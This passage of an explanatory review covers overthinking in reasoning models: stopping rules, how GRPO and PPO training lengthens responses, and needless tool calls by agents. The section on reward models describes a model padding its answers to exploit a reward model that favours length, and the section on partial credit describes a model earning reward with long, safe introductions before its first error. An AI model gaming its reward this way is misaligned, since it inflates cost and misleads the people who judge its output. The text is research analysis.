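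A deployed system cannot achieve this gain because it has no answer key. The hypothetical rule stops a chain only when the model's current answer is right, so it never loses accuracy by stopping too early. It also counts lucky guesses as correct. Someone who guesses independently ten times on a question with four options will pick the right one at least once in 94 percent of cases. A model's successive answers are far from independent, but any switching between options raises the apparent gain in the same way. *Thinking Past the Answer* argues against guessing as the main explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24 percent of those solved at some step) than on multiple-choice ones (11 percent). That is reasonable evidence that models abandon correct answers that they didn't merely guess, though the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

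A stopping rule that a system could use in practice did much worse. The researchers stopped each image model once its answer had stayed the same for a fixed number of steps. Waiting for five steps roughly halved the length and lowered average accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Waiting for two cut the length by 70 percent and lowered accuracy to 63.2 percent. The rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 percent to 18.4 and 14.1 percent, respectively. Some chains evidently leave the right answer and need the extra reasoning to return to it, so stopping early can leave them with a wrong one.

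*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* shows that the number of tokens a stopping rule could save depends heavily on the information available to it. With perfect hindsight about each chain, a rule could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2 percent of the token budget. With hindsight about each question, but one token cap for all 16 of its chains, it would need 35.0 percent. If it could only turn reasoning on or off for each question, it would need 71.4 percent, and its best possible accuracy would be about 73 percent, barely above the 72.3 percent of full reasoning. Most of the potential saving thus depends on information that appears only while the model is reasoning. The researchers adapted one published method of each type, and all three fell short of these limits.

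### What could serve as a stopping signal?

Agreement between successive answers is the simplest candidate. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after their trial answer first matched their final answer. This share, too, can only be measured in hindsight, because nobody knows the final answer while the model is still reasoning.

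In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 work through competition problems and recorded its answer when consecutive trial answers first agreed. Those answers were right 46.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent after the model had finished reasoning. The later steps therefore corrected more answers than they spoiled, for a net gain of 10.4 percentage points. This is the clearest result in favour of the insurance argument, and an agreement rule would remove those later steps.

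Liu and colleagues also compared five published stopping rules on the same model, averaging the results over five test sets. The rule that saved the most tokens cut them by 83 percent, but accuracy fell from 64.6 to 36.1 percent. DEER, which stops once the model is confident in its trial answer, kept accuracy at 64.5 percent but saved only 19 percent of tokens. Their own method, CALM, lets the model continue after its answers agree but suppresses the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". It saved 21 to 25 percent of tokens, and accuracy was one to two points higher than with full reasoning. Much of the benefit of continuing apparently comes from finishing the derivation, which the model can do without repeatedly changing its approach.

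Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for a signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to its own text. Their method, SAGE, keeps m unfinished chains at a time. For each one it samples 2m possible next steps, scores every resulting chain by the average log-probability of its tokens, and keeps the m best:

Φ = (1/k) × Σ log p(yᵢ | question, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

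Here yᵢ is the i-th token and k is the number of tokens so far. After each step, SAGE accepts a candidate chain if it ends with the marker that closes the reasoning. In a related search over single tokens, this marker ranked first among the likely next tokens when it appeared in a high-scoring chain. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit signal for when to stop and that ordinary sampling obscures it.

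On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84 percent with ordinary sampling and averaged 3,419 tokens. With SAGE and m = 4, it scored 92 percent and averaged 2,655. This comparison overstates SAGE's advantage in two ways. The 10,000-token cap probably cut off some of the ordinary responses, since the same model scored 91.6 percent on the full set with a much higher cap. The average length for SAGE also counts only the chain it returns, although with m = 4 it samples up to 32 candidate steps in every round and discards most of them. To answer a single question, SAGE surely generates more text than it saves.

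The signal may also not exist in ordinary reasoning. *The termination circuit: how reasoning models stop thinking*, a LessWrong forum post, examined the internal computation behind the closing marker in a 28-layer model. The model had often settled its answer about 30 percent of the way through the chain, but its tendency to stop stayed very low well past that point and jumped only when it wrote its final answer sentence. This is one informal analysis. If it holds more widely, SAGE works by finding chains that reach such a sentence early, and a system monitoring a single long chain would have no early signal to use.

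Huang and colleagues avoid the overhead of running SAGE at inference by using it in training instead. For each problem, two of the eight sample answers come from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling, and the trained model then answers in the usual way. Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2025 fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, while accuracy fell from 67.3 to 66.6 percent. The same training without SAGE reached the same accuracy with 13,981 tokens, so about half of the saving came from something other than SAGE, possibly the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens on responses during training.

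### Which problems and models benefit

The best token budget depends most on the difficulty of the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that the best budget for DeepSeek-R1-32B on MATH-500 is 1,000 tokens for the easiest of five difficulty levels and 7,500 for the hardest. A single cap for all questions would therefore waste tokens on easy questions or cut off the reasoning on hard ones.

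Stronger models gain more from reasoning on hard problems. In the October measurements, reasoning raised AIME scores from 2 to 85 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 21 to 48 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen gain is probably exaggerated, because that model always reasons in normal use and does unusually badly when it cannot. Similarly, SAGE mostly raised accuracy for the stronger model and the harder problems, and mostly saved tokens for the weaker model and the easier ones.

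Larger models also lost less by continuing too long. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, and AD fell from 13.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 8.9 at 32 billion. OR was nearly the same for both, at 67 and 69 percent. The larger model was better at keeping a right answer, but it wrote about as large a share of its reasoning after the peak. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest OR of the six models tested, at 41 percent, and the second-highest accuracy. It averaged about 5,000 reasoning tokens, compared with 7,600 to 11,000 for the other five.

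## Why does rewarding only the final answer lengthen reasoning?

Training with an outcome reward can lengthen reasoning for two reasons. The reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so text that raises the success rate even slightly also raises the expected reward, no matter how long it is. The formula that converts rewards into changes to the model can also treat long and short responses unequally. The first reason follows directly from how the reward works, but researchers disagree about how much the second adds to length.

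### The missing price

Suppose a model gets 97 percent of a certain kind of problem right using 300 tokens, and 97.5 percent using 3,000. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the short approach earns 0.970 points on average and the long one 0.975. Training will therefore tend to shift the model towards 3,000 tokens.

The long approach gets one more correct answer per 200 problems but uses 540,000 more tokens, which cost $13.50 at Opus 4.7's output price. That may be cheap for an engineering calculation and absurd for homework, but the reward doesn't include this cost, so the long approach scores higher in both cases. A penalty of just 0.002 points per 1,000 tokens would make the short approach score higher.

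If short and long reasoning were right equally often, they would earn the same reward, and training would favour neither. A model that already checked easy answers five times could then keep doing so indefinitely, because the reward would not discourage it.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, blame the growth of reasoning under correctness rewards on this kind of trade, in which a model writes far more to become marginally more likely to succeed. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 further on mathematics, with no charge for length:

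| Test set | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.1% → 92.1% | 3,994 → 5,006 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8% → 90.3% | 6,385 → 7,256 |
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% → 57.1% | 13,213 → 11,079 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% → 44.7% | 14,032 → 12,540 |

Responses grew by 25 percent on the easiest set, where accuracy did not change, and shrank by 11 to 16 percent on the two hardest, where accuracy rose by about five points. The pattern was the same in programming, where responses grew by 16 percent on the easier of two test sets and shrank by 5 percent on the harder one. In these runs, the outcome reward lengthened responses where the model had little left to gain, so it evidently doesn't lengthen all responses.

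The MATH500 result is consistent with the idea that responses grow because the reward doesn't penalize length, but it does not prove it. With four responses to each of 500 problems, a gain of half a point, as in the example above, would be too small to detect, so the extra 1,000 tokens may have improved accuracy slightly or not at all. They were not necessary, since the same starting model reached 94.0 percent with 1,764 tokens when trained with a reward that decreased as responses got longer.

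### How GRPO turns rewards into changes

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, and the algorithm compares the reward Rᵢ of each response with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, and std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the text of a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Training adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

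J = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ min( wᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio wᵢₜ is the probability the updated model assigns to token t of that response, divided by the probability the model assigned to that token when it generated the response. The ratio starts at 1. Clipping stops a single update from raising it much above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or lowering it much below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model.

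The factor 1/|oᵢ| is the one in dispute. Consider a group of four responses, two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes every advantage +1 or −1. Dividing by length gives these weights, leaving out the common factor 1/G:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | +1 | +0.002 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
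| Wrong | 500 | −1 | −0.002 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |

Training penalizes each token of the long wrong response one eighth as much as each token of the short wrong one. Among the correct responses, it reinforces each token of the shorter one twice as strongly.

Every token in a response also gets the same weight. If the 1,000-token correct response found its answer after 400 tokens and spent the other 600 rechecking it, training reinforces the rechecking as much as the solution. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that this equal credit, combined with the division by length, is the main reason responses grow during training, and that length penalties treat only a symptom.

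### The bias that Dr. GRPO removes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer responses as training progressed. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed that part of the growth came from dividing each response's loss by its length. This division favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong, so a model that is often wrong can learn to write longer wrong responses.

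Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In the group of four, every token of a correct response now has a weight of +0.5 and every token of a wrong one −0.5, up to a constant. The 4,000-token wrong response therefore counts eight times as much in total as the 500-token one.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If seven of eight responses are correct, the rewards differ from their mean by +0.125 and −0.875. The division roughly triples these differences, to +0.38 and −2.65, but only doubles them in an evenly split group.

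To test the correction, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Response length rose along with the reward in both runs. With GRPO it kept rising after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong responses on the test sets were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

The bias cannot explain the early growth in response length, which also occurred in the run without it. It is a good candidate for explaining why responses kept growing when there was little further improvement. The two runs differ in both divisions, though, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference came from dividing by length alone.

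The same bias appears in code for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, even though PPO's published formula does not divide by the length of each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. Teams that used PPO to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in response length had therefore not ruled out the bias as a cause.

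### An argument from the end of the response

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) also traces length to the training formula, but starts from PPO. PPO trains a second network that predicts, at each token, how much reward the response will eventually earn. When the true reward arrives at the end, the algorithm passes the difference between it and the prediction back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor λ at each step. With the usual λ of 0.95, less than 5 percent of that difference remains 60 tokens from the end.

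The total credit that reaches the tokens is then about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, whether the response has 500 tokens or 4,000. R is the final reward minus the network's last prediction. Averaging over a response of T tokens gives

average loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

plus an error from imperfect predictions. For a wrong response with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.02 at 500 tokens and 0.0025 at 4,000, one eighth as much, just as in the GRPO example. For a correct response with R = 1, it is −0.04 at 500 tokens and −0.005 at 4,000. Since training lowers the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

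The last step of this argument is less certain than the algebra. Training changes the probabilities of tokens in responses the model has already written. It can't set T directly, and a lower loss for long failures does not by itself make the next failure longer.

Their argument about GRPO addresses this more directly. It concerns the special token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes that token less probable where the model used it, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point. A positive advantage has the opposite effect. Only the sign of the advantage matters, so the effect would exist even without the division by length. But the argument leaves out the thousands of other tokens in the response, at which the model continued writing. A negative advantage lowers their probability too.

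Fatemi and colleagues also object to Liu, Chen and colleagues' reasoning because a longer response has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. They are right about the totals, since in the group of four, 500 tokens at 0.002 and 4,000 tokens at 0.00025 both come to 1. But the bias argument depends on the push on each token, which is still eight times weaker in the long response.

### What happened on hard and solvable problems

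Fatemi and colleagues tested their account on very small sets of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they repeated this with GRPO, responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so failure doesn't push the model towards longer responses, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model remains.

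They also used three sets of four AIME problems, which the model solved between 16 and 38 percent of the time before training. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets and with both algorithms.

In a larger test, they took finished reasoning models and trained them with PPO on only eight solvable problems. The reward included no length penalty, and yet responses became much shorter:

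| Model and test set | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 |
| 1.5B, science questions (MMLU-STEM) | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| 7B, science questions (MMLU-STEM) | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

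Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy was preserved, which is true on average across their four test sets. For both models, however, accuracy fell by one to three points on every mathematics set, and a gain on science questions made up the difference.

The reward may also have indirectly penalized very long reasoning. A response with no answer in the required box earned −1, the lowest score, while a wrong answer in the box earned −0.5. A response that reached the token limit before finishing would have had no box and earned −1.

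In these experiments, rewarding the final answer lengthened or shortened reasoning depending on whether the model could solve the training problems. Fatemi and colleagues also reverse the usual order of cause and effect. In their view, failure makes responses longer, some of the longer responses happen to reach the right answer, and training then reinforces them. Length and reward rose together in Liu, Chen and colleagues' runs, which is compatible with either order.

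### The case that the bias is small

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept that dividing by length biases GRPO but consider the effect there "not very significant". They argue that correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update, so the preference for short correct responses roughly offsets the preference for long wrong ones. They infer this from the formula and did not run GRPO with only the length division removed.

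They find a much larger effect in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a later algorithm from Qwen's developers. GSPO replaces the ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole response. When that ratio moves out of range, clipping removes the entire response from the update. With the usual settings, this removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

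In an experiment on an image-reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, responses grew longer under GRPO but shorter under GSPO, though only the training formula differed. Liu, Yin and colleagues then multiplied each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. For a text model with 30 billion parameters, the average response length rose from 6,757 tokens under GSPO to 11,014 with this correction, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 59.2 to 76.3 percent.

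Removing the division by length thus made responses longer here, whereas in Dr. GRPO it made them shorter. Dividing by length shortens responses when successes dominate the updates and lengthens them when failures do. The accuracy gain also shows that the length lost to the division had been useful to that model.

The training problems also affected response length. Under GSPO, the image model's responses got shorter when it trained on one collection of questions and longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added a set of harder mathematics problems.

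### The case that GRPO only amplifies

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, call GRPO "a faithful amplifier" of whatever link between length and correctness already exists in the model's samples. Their reasoning counts pushes towards and away from stopping. Every token except the last is a point where the model continued, so reinforcing it favours length, and the last token is the one where it stopped, so reinforcing it favours brevity. If every token in the group has the same weight apart from the advantage, the net pressure is

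Φ = Σᵢ Aᵢ × |oᵢ| = G × std(R) × (average correct length − average wrong length)

A positive Φ lengthens responses and a negative one shortens them. In the group of four, the correct responses average 750 tokens and the wrong ones 2,250, so Φ is 4 × 0.5 × (−1,500) = −3,000, and training shortens the responses. By this account, padding a response does not increase its reward, and length grows only when correct responses to a question are longer on average than wrong ones.

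The example with no length penalty satisfies that condition. If the model uses the 300-token and 3,000-token approaches equally often, its correct responses average 1,653 tokens and its wrong ones 1,527. This link between length and correctness is weak, but an outcome reward does nothing to offset it, and training can amplify it over many updates. Han and colleagues' argument therefore rules out the formula as the cause, but not the lack of a length penalty.

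The count is rough because it treats every token as an equally good place to stop, although a model would hardly ever stop halfway through an equation. In Han and colleagues' own GRPO runs, responses grew longer during training. If their analysis is right, correct responses must have been longer than incorrect ones within the GRPO groups.

### Do these analyses conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from different versions of the loss:

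| Analysis | How the loss weights tokens | Predicted effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | GRPO, dividing by the length of each response | Wrong responses grow, correct ones shrink |
| Fatemi and colleagues | PPO and GRPO, both averaging over each response | Failure lengthens, success shortens |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | GRPO and GSPO, both dividing by the length of each response | Small in GRPO, strong shortening in GSPO |
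| Han and colleagues | GRPO, dividing by the total tokens in the group | Follows the existing link between length and correctness |

Han and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which is the same for every response. Their version has already removed the unequal weighting that Liu, Chen and colleagues object to, so the two conclusions can both be true. A small change to the group of four makes the difference visible. Suppose both correct responses have 1,000 tokens, while the wrong ones still have 500 and 4,000. With equal token weights, Φ is 2,000 − 4,500 = −2,500, and training shortens. With GRPO's original division, the same count becomes

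Φ = −2 × Σᵢ Aᵢ / |oᵢ|

which is +0.0005. Training now lengthens, even though the wrong responses are longer on average, because it pushes hard against the short wrong response and barely at all against the long one. For the original group, the figure is −0.0015, so both versions shorten. GRPO in its original form is therefore not always a faithful amplifier, but the bias does not lengthen responses in every group either.

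Liu, Chen and colleagues disagree with Liu, Yin and colleagues about the size of the effect, even though both groups analyse the same GRPO formula. Settling this would require a training run that removes only the division by length from GRPO, and neither group reports one. Fatemi and colleagues agree with Liu, Chen and colleagues about the direction of the effect but disagree about the mechanism.

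### When length itself earns reward

Under an outcome reward, extra reasoning increases the expected reward only if it makes the answer more likely to be right. But many open-ended requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. If those people tended to choose longer responses, the reward model may score responses higher just for being longer. A language model trained against it can then raise its reward by padding its responses.

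Li and colleagues measured this using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and prompts from a public collection of chat comparisons. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of difficult chat requests, the average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A reward that decreased as responses got longer produced a slightly higher score, 92.8, with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the doubling in length was unnecessary.

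Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were worse. Training raised the scores that the reward model gave its responses, but on a second chat test, AlpacaEval, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

This growth is token inflation in the visible answer, and it can be explained without a flaw in GRPO's formula. The remedy also differs, because developers can retrain a biased reward model to ignore length, but a program that only checks the final answer has no such bias to remove.

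In mathematics, partial credit for reasoning can make responses longer again. Han and colleagues' method uses a second model to find the first mistake in a wrong response and treats the text before it more leniently. Giving that text as much positive credit as a correct response, rather than none, raised the average length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7 to 64.0 percent. A model could earn this credit by writing a long, safe introduction before its first error.

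### How much of this explains long reasoning on easy problems?

The division by length does not directly explain overthinking on easy problems very well. Most responses to these problems are correct, and among correct responses the division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO's clearest effect was on wrong responses, but when models overthink school mathematics, they typically keep checking an answer that is already correct.

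The lack of a length penalty is a better explanation, because it accounts for why training doesn't remove the extra checks. But it creates only weak pressure toward longer responses on easy problems. At a success rate of 97.25 percent, the average of the two approaches in the example, all eight responses in a group are correct about 80 percent of the time. Every advantage is then zero, so that question gives GRPO no training signal.

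Much of the length on easy problems therefore probably comes from elsewhere. Response length learned on one kind of problem can carry over to another. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics problems, and its responses to science questions shrank by two thirds. Similarly, a model that learns to write at length on problems it often fails could start doing so on easy ones. The training formula would then lengthen responses to easy problems indirectly, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

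Some of the checking also predates reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and proposed to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses that included such rechecking were not necessarily more accurate. An outcome reward could therefore preserve an existing habit of rechecking without penalizing it, while training made the model better at reaching correct answers.

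The evidence for how much each cause contributes comes mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies varied the length penalty and the formula separately when training a large reasoning model. In Li and colleagues' runs, responses to MATH500 grew by a quarter even though the objective in their paper doesn't divide by length, which suggests that the formula isn't essential. This result is suggestive at best, because Liu, Chen and colleagues often found that code departed from the published formula.

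## Why do agents make tool calls they do not need?

An outcome reward doesn't penalize tool calls or tokens, so an agent can make a call that adds nothing and still earn the full reward. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often 16 models make such calls. They first had each model answer every grade-school math problem in GSM8K eight times without tools. They classed a problem as simple for a model if at least half of its answers were right, and as complex otherwise. They then let the model choose whether to use a Python interpreter, which runs code that the model writes.

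| Models | Calls per problem, simple → complex | Accuracy on simple problems, without → with tool | Accuracy on complex problems, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 reached through an API, such as GPT-5.2 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| 4 trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 → 1.57 | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% |
| 6 general open models | 0.86 → 0.93 | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% |

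Zeng and colleagues report an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple problems, which is the mean of the three group averages. Weighting all 16 models equally gives 0.87. The groups made only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls on complex problems, so they hardly adjusted their calls to what the problems required.

All three groups lost accuracy on simple problems when they had the tool. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the extra text from the calls, which adds no information and interferes with the reasoning. Part of the loss may be a statistical effect. They seem to have used the same eight unaided answers to pick the simple problems and to set the baseline, so the baseline includes some lucky answers. This can't explain the largest drops, such as Llama-3.2-3B's fall from 88.6 to 39.4 percent, which suggests that the model could barely operate the tool. Qwen3-32B lost only 1.6 points, so the harm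 to a model that uses tools well may be small.

Models also called tools that were irrelevant to the request. On a standard test that offers only irrelevant tools, leading models made a call about 20 percent of the time and open models did so 37.5 percent of the time.

### Do models misjudge what they know?

Zeng and colleagues propose that one reason is that models underestimate their own knowledge. They collected 1,024 answers to each problem in a mixture of GSM8K and AIME without the tool, sorted the problems by the share of correct answers, and counted the calls in eight further runs with the tool. A model that judged its ability well would make fewer calls as that share rose, but they found no consistent relation. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90 percent of the time without the tool, and often made none on problems it solved less than 20 percent of the time.

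The absolute number of tool calls depends heavily on the set-up. Qwen3-8B made about 0.6 calls per GSM8K problem in the first experiment and 2.2 in a later one.

To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues trained two models to prefer correct runs with no more than one call to runs with many. Calls fell by 23 percent for Qwen3-8B and by 83 percent for ReTool-32B, a model trained to use tools, while average accuracy rose by one and three points respectively, so many of the calls were unnecessary. The result is weaker evidence of why the models made them, because training a model to prefer fewer calls should reduce calls whatever their cause.

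A model that simply underestimated itself would make needless calls but rarely miss a necessary one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted both errors in four small open models. They offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. A tool counted as unnecessary for a model only if the model had answered correctly in all ten unaided attempts. The figures are shares of all questions:

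| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Facts: needless calls | Facts: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Only Qwen3-8B on arithmetic seems to clearly underestimate its own ability. The strict standard somewhat inflates the number of missed calls, because it counts a tool as necessary if the model fails even one of ten attempts. Even so, the same model could overuse one tool and underuse another, which a general lack of confidence would not explain.

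### Does rewarding only the result add calls?

The other explanation is the missing price. Zeng and colleagues write the condition for a worthwhile call as

P(right with tool) − P(right without tool) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so any gain is enough.

Their evidence is that the models trained by reinforcement learning made 65 percent more calls on simple problems than the general open models. But this compares different models, and one of them, ReTool-32B, accounts for the gap. It averaged 3.09 calls, while the other three models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.87, almost the same as the open models.

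Following one model through training is a better test. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with the ReTool recipe, which has a model imitate examples of tool use and then applies reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per AIME problem. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 10 percent before the recipe to 40 percent after it, so some of the extra calls probably helped. Zeng and colleagues argue that many did not, because the model ended up making more calls than the most it had typically used in a correct answer before reinforcement learning. But the earlier model was weaker, and the problems it could not yet solve may need more calls.

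They then continued training the finished models with a new reward. It deducted 0.05 points for each call in a correct answer, but gave a full point to the correct answers with the fewest calls. Across three test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its accuracy fell from 51.9 to 50.8 percent. The 32-billion-parameter model made about 60 percent fewer calls with no overall loss of accuracy.

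This is close to a controlled test, though the new reward came with additional training and with groups of 32 sampled answers instead of 16. The group size probably mattered little, because the average stayed between 4.7 and 5.1 calls in separate runs with groups of 8, 16 and 32. However, those runs also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are.

The experiment supports the limited causal claim that training without a penalty on calls leaves many unnecessary ones in place. It doesn't show that an outcome reward always adds calls. After both stages of the recipe, the 32-billion-parameter model's calls on GSM8K fell from 1.0 to 0.5. On AIME 2024, its calls rose from 1.4 to 3.2 while its accuracy rose from 23 to 57 percent. That model learned to match its tool use to its need for help without any penalty on calls.

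### A signal that models do not act on

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, asked whether models lack the information to decide when to call a tool or have it and fail to use it. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 2,250 single-hop test tasks, which do not require a chain of dependent tool results. The tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and tracing procedures such as short programs, at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20 or name the capital of France, while a hard one might be to multiply numbers in the billions or answer a question about an invented treaty that exists only in the tool's database.

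Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. Some of these were needed, because it solves only about 75 percent of easy tasks without tools. If it spread its calls evenly across the tasks, about 1,100 went to tasks it could have solved without them. Qwen3-1.7B made only 864 calls, though it solves just 37 percent of easy tasks without tools.

Telling the models to use tools only if necessary saved just 0.06 calls per task on average. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly had a larger effect, but it also removed calls that the models needed. Averaged over six models, this instruction saved 0.55 calls per task on easy tasks and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. On hard tasks it saved only 0.35 calls and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, almost three times as large a loss per saved call. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which made 0.34 fewer calls per hard task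 with almost no loss of accuracy, probably because it had been making about two calls per task, some of which it did not need.

Sun and colleagues also had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. With this step, some Qwen models lost less accuracy when they made fewer tool calls on easy tasks, but accuracy on hard tasks still fell. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent.

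The researchers then looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which feeds into the choice of the next token. For 900 training tasks, Sun and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and noted whether the model could solve the task without tools. They used these records to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the probability that a task needs a tool:

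p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden states of all layers joined into one vector, and w and b are the fitted weights. Given one test task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe gave the first a higher p 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Probe&Prefill uses this estimate to write the opening of the model's response. If p is below a chosen threshold, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with a sentence that says a tool is needed. The model then continues the response and can still do the opposite of what the opening says. Raising the threshold avoids more tool calls but risks more errors.

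With the threshold at 0.5, Qwen3-4B's calls fell from 2,118 to 1,309, and its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 88.5 percent. The probe also worked better than asking the model whether it could solve the task directly. Using the model's answer to choose the opening sentence gave 87.1 percent accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4 percent for the probe.

Sun and colleagues report an average of 38 percent fewer calls and a loss of 1.7 points across all six models. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than average, losing about ten points. Llama-3.3-70B made about a third fewer calls and gained five points, but it did so at every threshold, so the probe's choice of sentence hardly mattered.

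This evidence does not fully support the claim that agents "already know" when to call tools. A probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but some of it may be how hard the task looks, since hard sums in this benchmark contain enormous numbers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. On six sets of open-domain questions, the probe trained on When2Tool ranked pairs correctly only 67 to 80 percent of the time.

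Cheng and colleagues fitted similar probes and found that most errors arose between the internal signal and the action. This suggests a competing explanation to the one in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, because calls unrelated to ability could occur when a model's estimate of its ability is wrong or when the model doesn't act on an accurate estimate. The second explanation looks more likely for arithmetic, where the probes worked well for most models. The signal was weaker for factual questions, where inaccurate estimates may play a larger part.

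### Agents that deliberate when they should act

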